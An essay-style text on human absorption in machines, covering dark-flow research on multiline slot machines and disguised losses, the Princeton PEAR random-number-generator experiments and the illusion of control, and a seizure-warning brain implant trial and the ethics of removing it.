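The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent fifteen years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). Patsy, one of the gamblers she interviewed, discovered the machines on trips to the grocery store. Her food money would be gone in twenty minutes, she said, and "I would be gone too, I'd just zone into the screen and disappear." Randall, an electronics engineer, said that at the machines "you can even erase yourself". A psychologist who treated gamblers told Schüll that his patients talked about "climbing into the screen and getting lost".

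The players in Schüll's article describe losing the boundary between themselves and the machine by disappearing into it. Patsy, for example, felt that she herself had gone. None of the players says that the machine felt like part of her body, so their reports of merging differ from that of Nicole, who felt that she had gained an arm when she used her robot arm.

Schüll met Patsy outside a Gamblers Anonymous meeting, and many of the other players she quotes had also lost control of their gambling, so they are not typical casino customers. Most of them preferred video poker, in which the player's choice of which cards to keep affects the odds, unlike anything a player does on an ordinary slot machine.

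These players did not seem to be trusting the machine to make them rich. Mollie, a hotel worker quoted by MIT News, said she was "not playing to win" but to stay in "that machine zone where nothing else matters". Lola, a waitress, said winning could disappoint her, especially early on. Patsy was annoyed when she got a royal flush because she had to stop and wait for someone to pay her.

If Mollie's goal was to stay in the zone, the machine reliably kept her there for as long as her money lasted. She may have understood the machine perfectly well and still spent her paycheques in two-day binges. Absorption also did not stop players from watching their credits. Lola became tense when she was down to twenty, because she would soon have to stop.

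### How the machine keeps play going

The players Schüll describes tried to avoid interruptions. Some put coin cups upside down on the neighbouring machines so that nobody would sit there. One player, Sharon, bought a litre of Pepsi and two packs of cigarettes before she started, so that waitresses would have no reason to approach her.

Manufacturers help players become absorbed. In an interview with Schüll, the design podcast 99% Invisible says they dropped the slot machine's lever to remove interruptions. Pressing a button is quicker than pulling a lever. In the laboratory, students tested by Murch and colleagues pressed the button every 3.7 seconds on average, and regular players were about as fast.

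Long runs of losses can also break the mood. A player on an old-fashioned machine bets on a single line of symbols and usually gets nothing, but modern machines let her spread her bet over 20 lines or more. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* reports that Harrigan and colleagues simulated the game Moneystorm for 5,000 spins with one line and 5,000 with 20. The share of spins that paid something was 15.4% with one line and 47.9% with 20.

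Many of those payments are smaller than the bet. Suppose a player bets a dollar by putting 5 cents on each of 20 lines, and one line pays 30 cents while the rest pay nothing. The machine plays a tune, animates the symbols that paid and counts up to 30 cents, even though the player has lost 70 cents. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

The machine plays the tune because one line returned six times its stake, but the player had to pay for all 20 lines. If she began with $20 and got the same result every time, the tune would play 28 times in a row and she would have 40 cents left. At 3.7 seconds a spin, that would take less than two minutes. Real machines take money more slowly. One that returned 92% of the money bet would keep 8 cents of each dollar on average, or about $78 an hour at the same pace and stake.

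### Dark flow

Csikszentmihalyi thought highly of flow, but he warned that a person could become "captive of a certain kind of order" and unwilling to face the rest of life. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) quotes this warning and uses "dark flow" to mean absorption that keeps people gambling. The paper adapts the term from a study of big-wave surfers who had become dependent on their sport.

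Researchers recruited regular slot players in the lobby of a casino in Ontario and analysed data from 136 of them. Each person played 250 spins on a 20-line game and 250 on a single-line game. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4% of the money bet. On the 20-line game, 82 spins paid something, but 49 of those were disguised losses, meaning they paid less than the bet. The single-line game paid on only 13 spins, in larger amounts. About three-quarters of the players preferred the 20-line game.

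After the 20-line game, players with more severe gambling problems reported more dark flow (a correlation of 0.57), as did players with more symptoms of depression (0.51). The link with gambling problems was somewhat weaker in the single-line game (0.49). Dixon and colleagues suggest that some people gamble because absorption gives them a rest from unhappy thoughts, which fits what Schüll's players told her.

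Later experiments by the same group found weaker links. In *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021) had 110 players try both kinds of game. They also report correlations from the group's intervening research with 129 frequent players. Dixon, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) published part of that research in *Reward reactivity and dark flow in slot-machine gambling*.

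| Year | Players | Correlation of dark flow with gambling problems | Correlation of dark flow with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 136 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 2019 | 129 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2021 | 110 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

Dark flow would account for about a third of the differences in players' gambling problems in the 2017 study, and about 4% in the 2021 study. Part of the drop may come from who took part, since including more extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. In 2017, the researchers deliberately sought out problem gamblers, who made up 39 of the 136 players, compared with 13 of the 110 in 2021.

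Kruger and colleagues offer another explanation. They interrupted play every 50 spins to ask people what they were thinking about, which probably disturbed their absorption. But players in the 2019 study apparently faced similar interruptions, and the link between dark flow and depression still appeared.

The 20-line game made little difference to how absorbed people felt. In 2021, they gave it an average flow score of 1.42 out of 4, compared with 1.32 for the single-line game, both between "slightly" and "moderately". The difference was clearer when players were interrupted and asked what they were thinking about. Among people playing their first game, those on the 20-line machine said they were thinking about the game at an average of 4.3 of 6 interruptions, compared with 3.3 for those on the single-line machine. Frequent rewards seem to hold attention, though few people in a casino lobby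 reach a trance like Patsy's.

### Do players know how often they win?

In the 2017 experiment, a hidden sensor measured how hard people pressed the spin button. They pressed harder after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and about as hard as after a small win. Dixon and colleagues conclude that players mistake these losses for wins. That is possible, but a hard press shows excitement rather than belief, and a player who knows she has lost 5 cents may still be pleased not to have lost 20.

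In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013) had 96 gamblers play 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Each set contained 28 real wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 ordinary losses. Afterwards, the players estimated how many times they had won more than they bet. Their average estimate was 36 with sound and 33 without.

They overestimated, but by less than the term "disguised" suggests. Someone who took every disguised loss for a win would have said 56. A few people may have been much further off than the average, and players with gambling problems, or at risk of them, gave higher estimates than the others. Novices also seem easier to fool, since the same paper cites an experiment in which most of them called disguised losses wins.

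The sound raised players' estimates of their wins without measurably changing their flow scores. This suggests the machine's feedback can mislead people without absorbing them more deeply. If so, changing the feedback should help even if players remain absorbed. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, replaced the cheerful sound after a disguised loss with a negative one. Players then reacted to disguised losses more as they would to ordinary losses, and in some conditions gave lower estimates of how often they had won.

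### What absorbed people miss

Schüll describes a player so absorbed that they did not notice the person at the next machine having a cardiac arrest. Murch and colleagues tested whether players noticed less dramatic events. They put a screen on each side of a real slot machine and, over half an hour, showed 700 white circles and 15 red squares drifting towards the machine. Players had to ignore the circles and press a button whenever they saw a red square.

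Both the 42 students and the 30 regular gamblers who did this spotted more than 80% of the squares on average. Among the regular gamblers, those with more severe gambling problems missed more. But people who said they felt more flow or more dissociation did not miss significantly more squares. There were only 15 squares and most people saw nearly all of them, so a modest link could easily have gone undetected. Still, the results don't support the idea that a supervisor could use operators' reports of absorption to tell whether they were missing things.

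Even the link with gambling problems is uncertain. Murch and colleagues point out that problem gamblers often have trouble with attention in general. *A Systematic Review of Attentional Bias in Problem Gambling* describes two earlier experiments by Diskin and Hodgins that show how much this could matter. In the first, 12 problem gamblers reacted more slowly than 11 occasional gamblers to lights that came on while they played, a large difference of 1.18 standard deviations. Diskin and Hodgins then repeated the experiment with 30 people and also measured how fast each person reacted when not gambling. The overall difference shrank to 0.05 standard deviations, although the order of the tasks affected the two groups differently.

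Film and television viewers who were more immersed reacted more slowly to a second task, according to *Audience immersion*. They only had to watch, which makes them a little like a control-room operator on a quiet night, though the operator's screen is less engaging.

In *Shielding the Mind With Flow* (Lingelbach, Vorreuther and colleagues, 2025), thirteen people played a computer game that required skill, collecting diamonds and avoiding enemies. In the easy version, an enemy appeared every 45 seconds; in the overloaded version, one appeared every second, until there were as many as 180. In the version meant to produce flow, enemies appeared slightly faster than the rate each player had said they enjoyed, with no more than five at a time. While playing, participants silently counted rare tones, and electrodes recorded their brain activity.

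People played better and felt better in the flow version than in the overload version. Their brain responses to the tones differed between the easy version and each of the other two. Lingelbach and colleagues propose that flow shields a player from distraction. However, they found similar levels of neural engagement in flow and overload, so part of this shielding may come from being busy. They also can't say how many tones people missed in flow, because they recorded only each player's total count, and a missed tone and an imagined one cancel out in that total.

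This kind of research risks circular reasoning. *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games*, a review, notes that matching difficulty to skill doesn't guarantee flow. Some researchers therefore use people's inattention to outside sounds as a sign that flow has occurred. That is reasonable, but they can't then use the same inattention as evidence that flow makes people miss things.

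### From the casino to skilled work

Randall, the engineer who said he could erase himself, also raced cars. He told Schüll that racing and video poker both made him feel he was "bending" time. But a racing driver who brakes too late finds out at the next corner, while a slot machine can play a tune when the player has lost 70 cents, which can make the loss easier to miss.

In most skilled work, as in racing, feedback depends at least partly on how well the person is doing, so absorption should help her notice some errors. In Kruger's experiment, players who reported more flow were also more often thinking about the game when interrupted, and a pilot or programmer who is thinking about her work is better placed to notice when it goes wrong. *Flow States and Associated Changes in Spatial and Temporal Processing* found that musicians who reported more flow showed changes on a test of attention,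 which it interprets as less distractibility. Being less distractible is useful for playing a difficult passage, but perhaps less useful for noticing an alarm.

Tozman and colleagues (2015), whom Murch and colleagues cite, linked flow in a driving simulator to drivers' heart rhythms. Heart rhythms may help to show when a driver is in flow, but a safety engineer would also want to know whether flow makes drivers miss hazards such as pedestrians. An experimenter could test this by placing hazards on the road ahead and at the edge of the driver's view, then comparing how many the driver missed on drives with more and less flow. Flow would probably increase misses most at the edge of the driver's view.

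Feedback at work can also be misleading. A control-room operator who dismisses alarms quickly gets a clear screen, even if she hasn't dealt with what caused them. A drone crew that forgets to update the lost-link plan still sees a flight that seems to be going well. Absorption may then keep people's attention on the signals that make everything look fine, as it can for a slot player listening to the machine's tunes. A display would serve them better if it showed the result they care about, such as the tank pressure for the operator or the money left in the account for the player.

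Murch and colleagues recommend that warnings to gamblers either grab their attention or appear during pauses in play, since an absorbed player may not notice a message beside the screen. The same advice seems sensible for operators. But people who enjoy being absorbed have a reason to remove interruptions, as Sharon did with her Pepsi and cigarettes, and an operator may turn down a persistent alarm.

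## Operators who tried to influence random-number generators at Princeton

At the Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research laboratory (PEAR), volunteers sat in front of an electronic random-number generator and tried to push its output up or down without touching it. The laboratory, which ran from 1979 to 2007, was founded by Robert Jahn, a rocket-propulsion specialist who was then Princeton University's dean of engineering, and managed by Brenda Dunne, a developmental psychologist. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research (PEAR) Laboratory*, the first major gift came from James McDonnell of the McDonnell Douglas aircraft company, who thought it important to study whether consciousness could affect sensitive instruments in a setting as emotionally intense as a cockpit.

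PEAR called its volunteers operators, and its researchers wrote that a sense of "resonance" went with the effects they found. It was disputed whether the operators at Princeton controlled anything at all, whereas Nicole's robot arm did respond to her brain activity and the Mars rovers did carry out their team's plans.

### An electronic coin-tosser

The machine amplified the electrical noise in a semiconductor and sampled it a thousand times a second, getting either a positive or a negative pulse each time. A circuit compared the pulses with a template that alternated between positive and negative, and counted the matches. If a fault made positive pulses too common, it would add matches at one step and remove them at the next, leaving the count about the same. Each trial had 200 samples, so the average score was 100.

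Operators tried to get high scores, to get low scores or, as a baseline, to do nothing. The computer recorded the operator's intention before each run. Lights on the machine showed the latest score, and a line on a screen rose or fell with the running total. A full series had between 1,000 and 5,000 trials for each intention.

An operator trying to raise the score would have had trouble noticing a fault, because an upward bias in the generator would have looked like success. To detect faults, PEAR relied instead on voltage and temperature monitors, duplicate counters and millions of unattended trials. It also judged the results mainly by the difference between high and low efforts, because a steady upward bias would raise both equally and cancel out.

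### What "resonance" meant

In *Change the Rules!*, Jahn and Dunne (2008) say that a "sense of resonance or coherence" always accompanied the effects in their laboratory. They associate emotional resonance with bonding, meaning and personal importance. They have also claimed that the more an operator felt a "resonant bond" with the machine, the further its output was likely to move.

This is the researchers' paraphrase, and their passage on resonance quotes no operator, so it is unclear whether people said that they felt at one with the machine, said something vaguer, or agreed when someone suggested the word. The operators were unpaid and anonymous, and had little reason to invent such a feeling. But Jahn and Dunne also wanted experimenters to pay attention to the atmosphere of the laboratory, the treatment of operators and their own expectations, which they thought helped to produce the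 effects. Psychologists worry about much the same factors because they can create demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to say or do what they think the experimenters want.

It is also hard to say what operators were doing when they felt resonance. *Operator-Related Anomalies in a Random Mechanical Cascade* (Dunne, Nelson and Jahn, 1988) describes a related experiment in which operators sat on a couch about eight feet from a large machine that dropped 9,000 polystyrene balls through 330 pegs. They tried to make more balls land on the left or the right, with no training and using whatever mental strategy they liked. The 25 operators produced a highly significant difference between left and right efforts, but all of it came from the left efforts, and the results of the right efforts were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. An operator who reported feeling resonance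 while trying to send the balls right could have been sincere, but on the laboratory's own figures such efforts had no detectable effect on average.

### One bit in ten thousand

*Correlations of Random Binary Sequences with Pre-Stated Operator Intention*, a 1997 review by Jahn, Dunne and colleagues, presents twelve years of results from the main experiment. Ninety-one operators completed 522 series, totaling nearly 2.5 million trials.

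| Intention | Trials | Average score | Shift from 100 | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 839,800 | 100.026 | +0.026 | 3.37 |
| Baseline | 820,750 | 100.013 | +0.013 | 1.71 |
| Low | 836,650 | 99.984 | −0.016 | −2.02 |

The high and low averages differ by 0.042. If the generator was fair and the records were sound, a difference at least that large in the intended direction should occur about once in 14,000 experiments of this size. About 57% of the series went in the intended direction, roughly what a shift of this size would produce in series of this average length. But only 47 of the 91 operators had overall results in the direction they intended, about as many as expected by chance.

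Could an operator have felt the effect? The score of a single trial varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(200 × ¼), or about 7.07. Averaging *n* trials divides this by √*n*, so the average of 1,000 trials has a standard error of 7.07/√1,000, or about 0.22. The claimed upward shift, 0.026, is less than an eighth of that. At one trial per second, a typical pace for these devices, the comparison looks like this:

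| Trials averaged | Time needed | Typical chance variation in the average | Claimed upward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 7.07 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 0.22 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| 300,000 | 83 hours | 0.013 | 0.026 |

In 1,000 trials, the operator's supposed influence would add 26 matches to an expected total of 100,000, while chance would typically move the total by about 224 in either direction. She would finish above 100,000 about 55% of the time instead of 50%. She would have to try to raise the total for more than 80 hours before the claimed shift reached two standard errors. Even if everything PEAR claimed is true, when she saw the line climb during a session, almost all of the climb was due to chance.

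Some operators may have been better than average. The Skeptic's Dictionary cites the psychologist Ray Hyman, who found that one woman had supplied 23% of the data then available, with a hit rate of 50.05%. That is 0.1 extra hits per trial, roughly four times the claimed upward shift. At that rate, she would still have had fewer hits than chance predicts in about one in three runs of 1,000 trials.

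Jahn and Dunne could answer that resonance helps cause the effect rather than letting the operator perceive it. They reported similar results from operators thousands of miles away, and from operators who made their effort before or after the machine ran. If those results are right, the feeling of resonance didn't depend on watching the screen, but the operator had no way to check whether it meant anything.

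Casino profits, a popular objection to such claims, can't rule out an effect this small. In *Psychic Powers*, a 1994 article, McCrone describes gamblers in Las Vegas concentrating on slot machines that still kept 2.6 cents of every dollar. Jahn replied, correctly, that an effect as small as his could easily be lost in a casino's odds. On an even-money bet, an advantage of one part in 10,000 is worth about 0.02 cents per dollar.

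### Three laboratories try again

An effect this small could also come from an equally small flaw, such as an occasional recording error, so it is important that other groups try to reproduce it. In 1996, PEAR joined with groups in Freiburg and Giessen to repeat the experiment. *Mind/Machine Interaction Consortium* (Jahn, Dunne and colleagues, 2000) reports the results. Each of the three laboratories completed 250 series of 3,000 trials, divided equally between high, low and baseline. They used identical noise sources and much the same procedure, with 227 operators in total. The groups agreed in advance that the main test would be the difference between high and low.

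All three laboratories found a difference in the intended direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The difference was about a tenth the size of the earlier one and was not statistically significant. With 750,000 trials for each intention, the standard error of this difference is about 0.0115. If the original shift of 0.042 had been real and stable, the three laboratories together would have had about a 98% chance of finding a significant result at the 5% level. A tenth of that shift would be about a third of a standard error.

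Jahn and colleagues did not conclude that the effect was absent. They pointed to "structural anomalies", including a smaller spread of scores than expected, irregular patterns in the order of the series, and results that varied with the type of feedback and the length of the runs. They compared the data with 5,000 computer simulations and judged that the patterns together went well beyond chance.

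The simulations were a sensible precaution, because 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if nothing is going on, and simulations can allow for that. But a pattern that nobody predicted still can't confirm the original claim. The operators had been trying to move the average, not to narrow the spread, and the 1997 review had found no significant change in the spread. The consortium itself considered the switch from one kind of anomaly to another a sign that it did not understand the phenomenon.

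In *The PEAR Proposition*, Jeffers (2006), a physicist at York University in Ontario, draws the more obvious conclusion, emphasising that even PEAR could not produce a credible effect in the replication. He had earlier asked more than 80 people to influence a beam of light passing through a slit, and found only chance results. Jahn told McCrone that he had expected that experiment to work.

### The trouble with the baseline

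Jeffers also objects to the baseline data, which at first looked too good. In a 1987 book, Jahn and Dunne reported that none of 76 baseline series had gone past the 5% limit in either direction, though seven or eight would be expected to by chance. The probability that none would is about 1 in 3,000. Jahn and Dunne suggested that operators had wanted a good baseline, consciously or not, and had produced one.

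The psychologist James Alcock, a sceptic, told McCrone that this pattern would be expected if some extreme baseline scores had ended up in the high and low data. He had no evidence of fraud and said that honest mix-ups could have caused it. Jahn replied that any error would have to affect the database, the printed record and the operators' logbook in the same way.

In the full 1997 data, the baseline drifted upwards, and Jeffers argues that it was non-random by PEAR's own criterion. His argument is weaker than he suggests, because the drift is significant at the 5% level only if one counts deviations in a single direction, and nobody had predicted a direction for the baseline. If one counts both directions, a fair generator would drift that far about 9% of the time. A bigger problem for PEAR is that the average for high efforts was only 0.013 above the baseline, little more than one standard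 error. And if operators can influence the baseline without meaning to, as Jahn and Dunne proposed, it is not much use as a control.

Critics also worried that one person was responsible for the effect. According to McCrone, one participant, whom sceptics believed to be on PEAR's staff, had contributed about 15% of the trials in a larger set of data but half of the successes. Without those trials, the low scores fell to chance and the high scores came close to the usual limit of significance. Jahn answered that four or five others had stronger effects over fewer trials, and that among 100 people a few were bound to score well. Both points are true, but chance would also produce a few high scorers, especially among people with few trials. The Skeptic's Dictionary reports that the parapsychologist Dean Radin believes the charge that one person was responsible has been tested and is groundless.

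Other findings also changed. In 1988, Dunne and colleagues wrote that results seemed not to depend much on the source of the numbers, even when the source was a fixed formula that only imitates randomness. By 1997, Jahn and colleagues reported no overall effect with formula-driven sources. ICRL, which Jahn and Dunne founded to continue the work, still describes the effects as established "beyond any reasonable doubt" in *Understanding Consciousness for a Better Tomorrow*. In a 2008 essay, Jahn and Dunne called the effects "only irregularly replicable", which is closer to the evidence.

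### The illusion of control

If the operators had no influence, the psychologist Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) explains much of why they might have felt that they did. She defined this illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the real odds justify, and thought that people develop it when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as choice, practice or competition. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later asked an average of $8.67 to sell it, compared with $1.96 for those who had not chosen theirs. A high price could also reflect attachment to the ticket, so it is not a pure measure of how likely people thought they were to win.

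In *Heads I Win, Tails It's Chance* (1975), Langer and Roth asked students to predict coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was told they were right half the time. Students whose successes came early rated their own ability higher than did students whose successes came late. In *Illusions of Control* (1998), Thompson, Armstrong and Thomas proposed that people judge their control by whether they intended an outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and their actions. This usually works, because people who flip a switch to get light generally do cause the light.

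PEAR's operators had an intention, often a choice about the order of their efforts, and a moving line to watch. Watching the line could easily encourage them, because a running total of fair coin tosses tends to drift away from its starting point and stay on one side for a long time. The arcsine law implies that in about 30% of sessions, the line will spend at least four-fifths of the session on the side the operator wants, even if nobody influences it. In such a session, an operator would see the machine's output match her intention for most of a quarter of an hour.

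Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, found that people overestimate their control when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot. If that holds for operators of real machines, the control ratings given by someone who controls nothing and someone who controls nearly everything will be closer together than they should be.

With a robot arm or a brain implant, it is hard to separate the feeling of union from the control that may have caused it. Operators at Princeton apparently reported a bond with a machine, although nobody has established that they controlled it, and any control they had was too slight to notice. A sincere report of such a bond is therefore not necessarily evidence of control.

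An experimenter could test whether the wandering line caused the feeling by showing some operators the live output and others a recording, then asking both groups how much resonance they felt. Jahn and Dunne might have rejected an ordinary recording, since they believed that people could influence a run before or after it took place. They would have had little reason to object to a sequence produced by a fixed formula, because their own data showed no effect on such sequences.

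## A patient who said her seizure-warning implant "became me"

Each patient in an Australian epilepsy trial had an implant that monitored their brain and warned them when a seizure was likely. The patients decided what to do about a warning, and they had no machine to steer, unlike the operators at Princeton, who tried to influence one. One patient still said that the implant "became me". Someone who merges with a robot arm feels that she has gained a limb, but this patient seems to have felt that she had gained a kind of foresight. Whether she really had depended on how good the warnings were.

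### From brain signals to a coloured light

*Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial. NeuroVista, the device's maker, funded it. Fifteen adults took part, all with between two and twelve disabling seizures a month and epilepsy that drugs had failed to control.

Surgeons placed 16 electrodes on the surface of each patient's brain and ran leads down through the neck to a unit below the collarbone. The unit sent the signals to a handheld device, which showed a red light when the risk of a seizure was high, white when it was intermediate and blue when it was low. The system did not act on the brain. A patient who saw red could take medication, lie down somewhere safe or carry on.

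DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019), in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, explain how NeuroVista fitted the algorithm to each patient. At first the implant only recorded brain activity and gave no warnings, until it had captured enough seizures. Six filters and three kinds of analysis, applied to 16 electrodes, gave 288 measurements. NeuroVista picked the 16 measurements that best distinguished the run-up to that patient's seizures from the rest of the time, and a program combined them into an estimate of risk.

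Before a patient could receive warnings, the red light had to pick up more than 65% of the seizures in her recordings and do better than chance. The second condition matters because a light that comes on at random for a quarter of the day will be on for about a quarter of the seizures. Three patients' algorithms failed the test, and a fourth patient had the implant removed beforehand. The other 11 began to receive warnings.

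### "Nothing could stop me"

*Embodiment and Estrangement* reports interviews with six of the fifteen patients, five in person and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1, for instance, took up activities such as cricket, but did not think the device had changed him as a person.

Only Patient 6 described merging with the device. She said it was "like an alien at first". Later she compared it to a teddy bear, always there beside the bed, and in the end she described it as herself, saying "with this device I found myself". She said that she could bake and bathe safely and that "nothing could stop me". Even she did not describe the device in only one way, since a teddy bear is a companion rather than a part of oneself.

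Patient 3 had the opposite experience. She used to pretend that her epilepsy didn't exist, and felt strange only during seizures. Now the device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel sick all the time and unable to control what she was going to do. She became depressed again. Patient 4 ignored the signals and did not consider the technology an integral part of themselves.

Three of the four patients who gained confidence did not say they had merged with the device. Two of the researchers, Cook and O'Brien, had also run the trial, which could have made patients reluctant to seem ungrateful, though evidently not Patient 3.

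### How often the warnings were right

Ten patients received warnings for at least four months. DiLorenzo and colleagues reproduce the trial's results for each of them.

| Patient | Seizures recorded | Seizures under red light | Time under red light | Time under blue light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 49 | 3 | 100% | 3% | 88% |
| Man, 44 | 3 | 100% | 31% | 56% |
| Man, 26 | 7 | 86% | 27% | 7% |
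| Man, 36 | 21 | 71% | 41% | Not enabled |
| Man, 48 | 36 | 63% | 28% | Not enabled |
| Man, 50 | 26 | 57% | 28% | Not enabled |
| Woman, 22 | 58 | 56% | 29% | Not enabled |
| Woman, 53 | 11 | 56% | 15% | 26% |
| Woman, 50 | 109 | 54% | 17% | Not enabled |
| Woman, 51 | 49 | 18% | 11% | 48% |

The third column shows the device's sensitivity, the share of seizures it warned of. Sensitivity averaged 66% across patients, but it tended to be lower for patients with many seizures, so the red light was on for only about 53% of all 323 seizures. Six of the ten devices fell below the 65% they had needed to reach on the recordings.

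Two devices had a perfect score, but they were not equally good. A light that was red at random 31% of the time would have a 3% chance of being red for all three of the 44-year-old man's seizures. The 49-year-old woman's light was red for about 43 minutes a day, and a random light that was red for that long would have about a one in 37,000 chance of being red for all of her seizures. The 51-year-old woman, at the other end of the table, had seizures slightly more often per hour under the white light than under the red.

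Most warnings could be false even when the device missed no seizures. DiLorenzo and colleagues show a 14-day stretch with six red warnings and two seizures, both of which occurred during a red warning. A 19-day stretch had eight red warnings and three seizures, and the warnings for those seizures came 15, 6 and 30 minutes ahead. Across the trial, warning times averaged 114 minutes and ranged from 5 minutes to 16 hours.

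The sensitivity figures may also slightly understate the device's performance. If a patient took medication when the light turned red and so avoided a seizure, the warning would count as a false warning instead of a success.

### A bath without a warning

Rita Leggett, who took part in the trial, was at the hairdresser when her device first warned her. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* on downes.ca, the light went from white to red, and she had time to get home and into bed. Trusting the red light carried little risk, since a false warning would only have interrupted a visit to the hairdresser. Trusting the absence of a red light is more dangerous, for example when someone gets into a bath because the device has given no warning.

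Suppose a woman has six seizures a month and has never dared to bathe alone. With the device, she takes a half-hour bath alone every day unless the light is red. Let *s* be the share of seizures that happen under the red light and *r* the share of time for which it is on. All the other seizures fall in the remaining time, so the risk in an hour without the red light, compared with an average hour, is

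(1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*)

If the light comes on at random, *s* equals *r* and the result is 1, so the light is no help. With the trial's averages, 66% for *s* and 23% for *r*, the result is 0.44, so the device more than halves the danger of each bath.

She spends 15 of the month's 720 hours in the bath. If she ignored the light, she could expect 1.5 seizures there a year. With the average device, she can expect 0.66, or about two every three years, and with the least accurate one almost 1.4. Any of these seizures could drown her. Before she had the device, she expected none, because she didn't bathe alone. So a device that makes every bath safer can still put her in more danger if it persuades her to take baths that she would otherwise have avoided. (The sum assumes that seizures are equally likely at any hour and that she always gets out in time when the light turns red.)

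She would do much better to wait for the blue light. Five of the ten patients had one, and four of them never had a seizure while it was on, though they had only 24 seizures between them. Even the 26-year-old man, whose light was blue 7% of the time, had about an hour and forty minutes of it a day. The other five patients had no blue light, so the white light was the best signal they could get.

She may still reasonably choose to take a bath, accepting some risk in exchange for privacy and independence. DiLorenzo and colleagues point out that many patients spend less than 1% of their time having seizures but live with the uncertainty for all their waking hours. But she can make that choice properly only if she knows that a white light does not mean she is safe.

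### Was Patient 6 right to be so confident?

*Embodiment and Estrangement* gives "nothing could stop me" as an example of a distorted perception of one's capacities. It then concedes that first-person accounts give too little context to judge their accuracy. That is correct, and it undermines the example. The phrase may also be a normal way to talk after years of being limited by epilepsy.

The table doesn't show how accurate Patient 6's device was, because the trial and the interviews use different patient numbers. Patient 6 in the interviews is a woman, while number 6 in the trial is a 62-year-old man whose algorithm failed the test. The devices of the five women in the table ranged from the best of the ten to the worst.

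Patient 4's indifference is just as hard to judge. Lee and See would call it disuse if the device was accurate, but ignoring a device that missed four seizures in five would be sensible. Patient 3's light was probably not "always red", since none of the five women had a red light for more than 29% of the time. But 29% is about seven hours a day, which is long enough to seem constant.

Researchers could have compared what patients did under each light to tell justified confidence from over-trust. The system already recorded the lights and the seizures, so they would only have needed a diary of baths, cooking and other risky activities. A patient whose confidence was justified would bathe more readily under a blue light than under a white one, while a patient who over-trusted the device would treat the two alike.

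Patients could miss the device's failures, because a patient who doesn't notice a seizure can't notice that the device failed to warn of it. Many of them didn't know how many seizures they had. At enrolment, the 22-year-old woman estimated seven a month, but the implant recorded about 127. She had been having 10 to 20 a night, which probably explained why she was drowsy in the daytime. Other patients overestimated how many seizures they had.

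False warnings are no easier to recognise, because if she takes medication after a warning and no seizure follows, she can't tell whether the drug prevented one or none was coming. She may credit the device with preventing a seizure in either case. Someone steering a robot arm with her brain can at least see when the arm goes the wrong way, even if she blames herself.

The trial's average results also don't settle whether the device helped. After four months, anxiety, depression, seizure severity and quality of life had not changed significantly. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and an average could also hide one patient who flourished and another who became depressed.

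### When the implant comes out

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013. Nobody was left to repair the implants or replace their batteries, so patients who still had them faced another operation to remove them.

In *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) report interviews with one participant over six years. She had felt more capable with the implant and reported lasting trauma after its removal. They call hers the first reported case of its kind and possible evidence that the removal infringed her rights. The Star-Telegram identifies her as Leggett. In an article reproduced on the blog jmason.ie (2024), she says of herself and the device, "we became one".

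Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, analyse the case of "patient R", whose sense of agency and self was disrupted when she lost her implant. The accounts of Patient 6, Leggett and patient R are similar and may all describe the same woman. The similarity doesn't prove this, but anyone weighing the evidence for lasting harm should not assume these are three separate cases.

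Ienca told MIT Technology Review that if an implant could become part of a person's self, only medical necessity would justify removing it without consent. He compared such a removal to taking out an organ. According to Star-Telegram, the case report invoked the right to mental integrity in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter doesn't bind a company running a trial in Melbourne, so invoking it works better as a moral argument than as a legal one.

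Some philosophers go further and argue that an implant can be part of the mind. The extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, holds that objects outside the brain can be part of a person's thinking if they play the right role in it. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) suggests that if the thesis is true, a right to mental integrity could protect the device as well as the brain.

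*Consent in flux* lists trust among the criteria by which Cassinadri and Ienca count patient R's implant as part of her mind. This is awkward for safety, because by that criterion an implant may count less as part of a patient's mind if she checks each warning against what happens next than if she never doubts it.

### Can earlier consent expire?

Patients in such trials often agree in advance to have the device removed at the end. In *Consent in flux* (2026), Zhao and Lin distinguish between whether the patient gave valid consent when she signed and whether her consent to removal still has authority after she has lived with the device.

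Zhao and Lin think a patient's consent to having the implant removed can be valid when she gives it but no longer be enough later. Before the operation, she can't know what it will be like to depend on the implant. Later it may have become part of how she acts and who she feels she is. Removing it would then mean something different from what she had agreed to, so her doctors should ask her again. This argument applies when a patient relies on the device and also experiences it as part of herself, not to every life-changing treatment.

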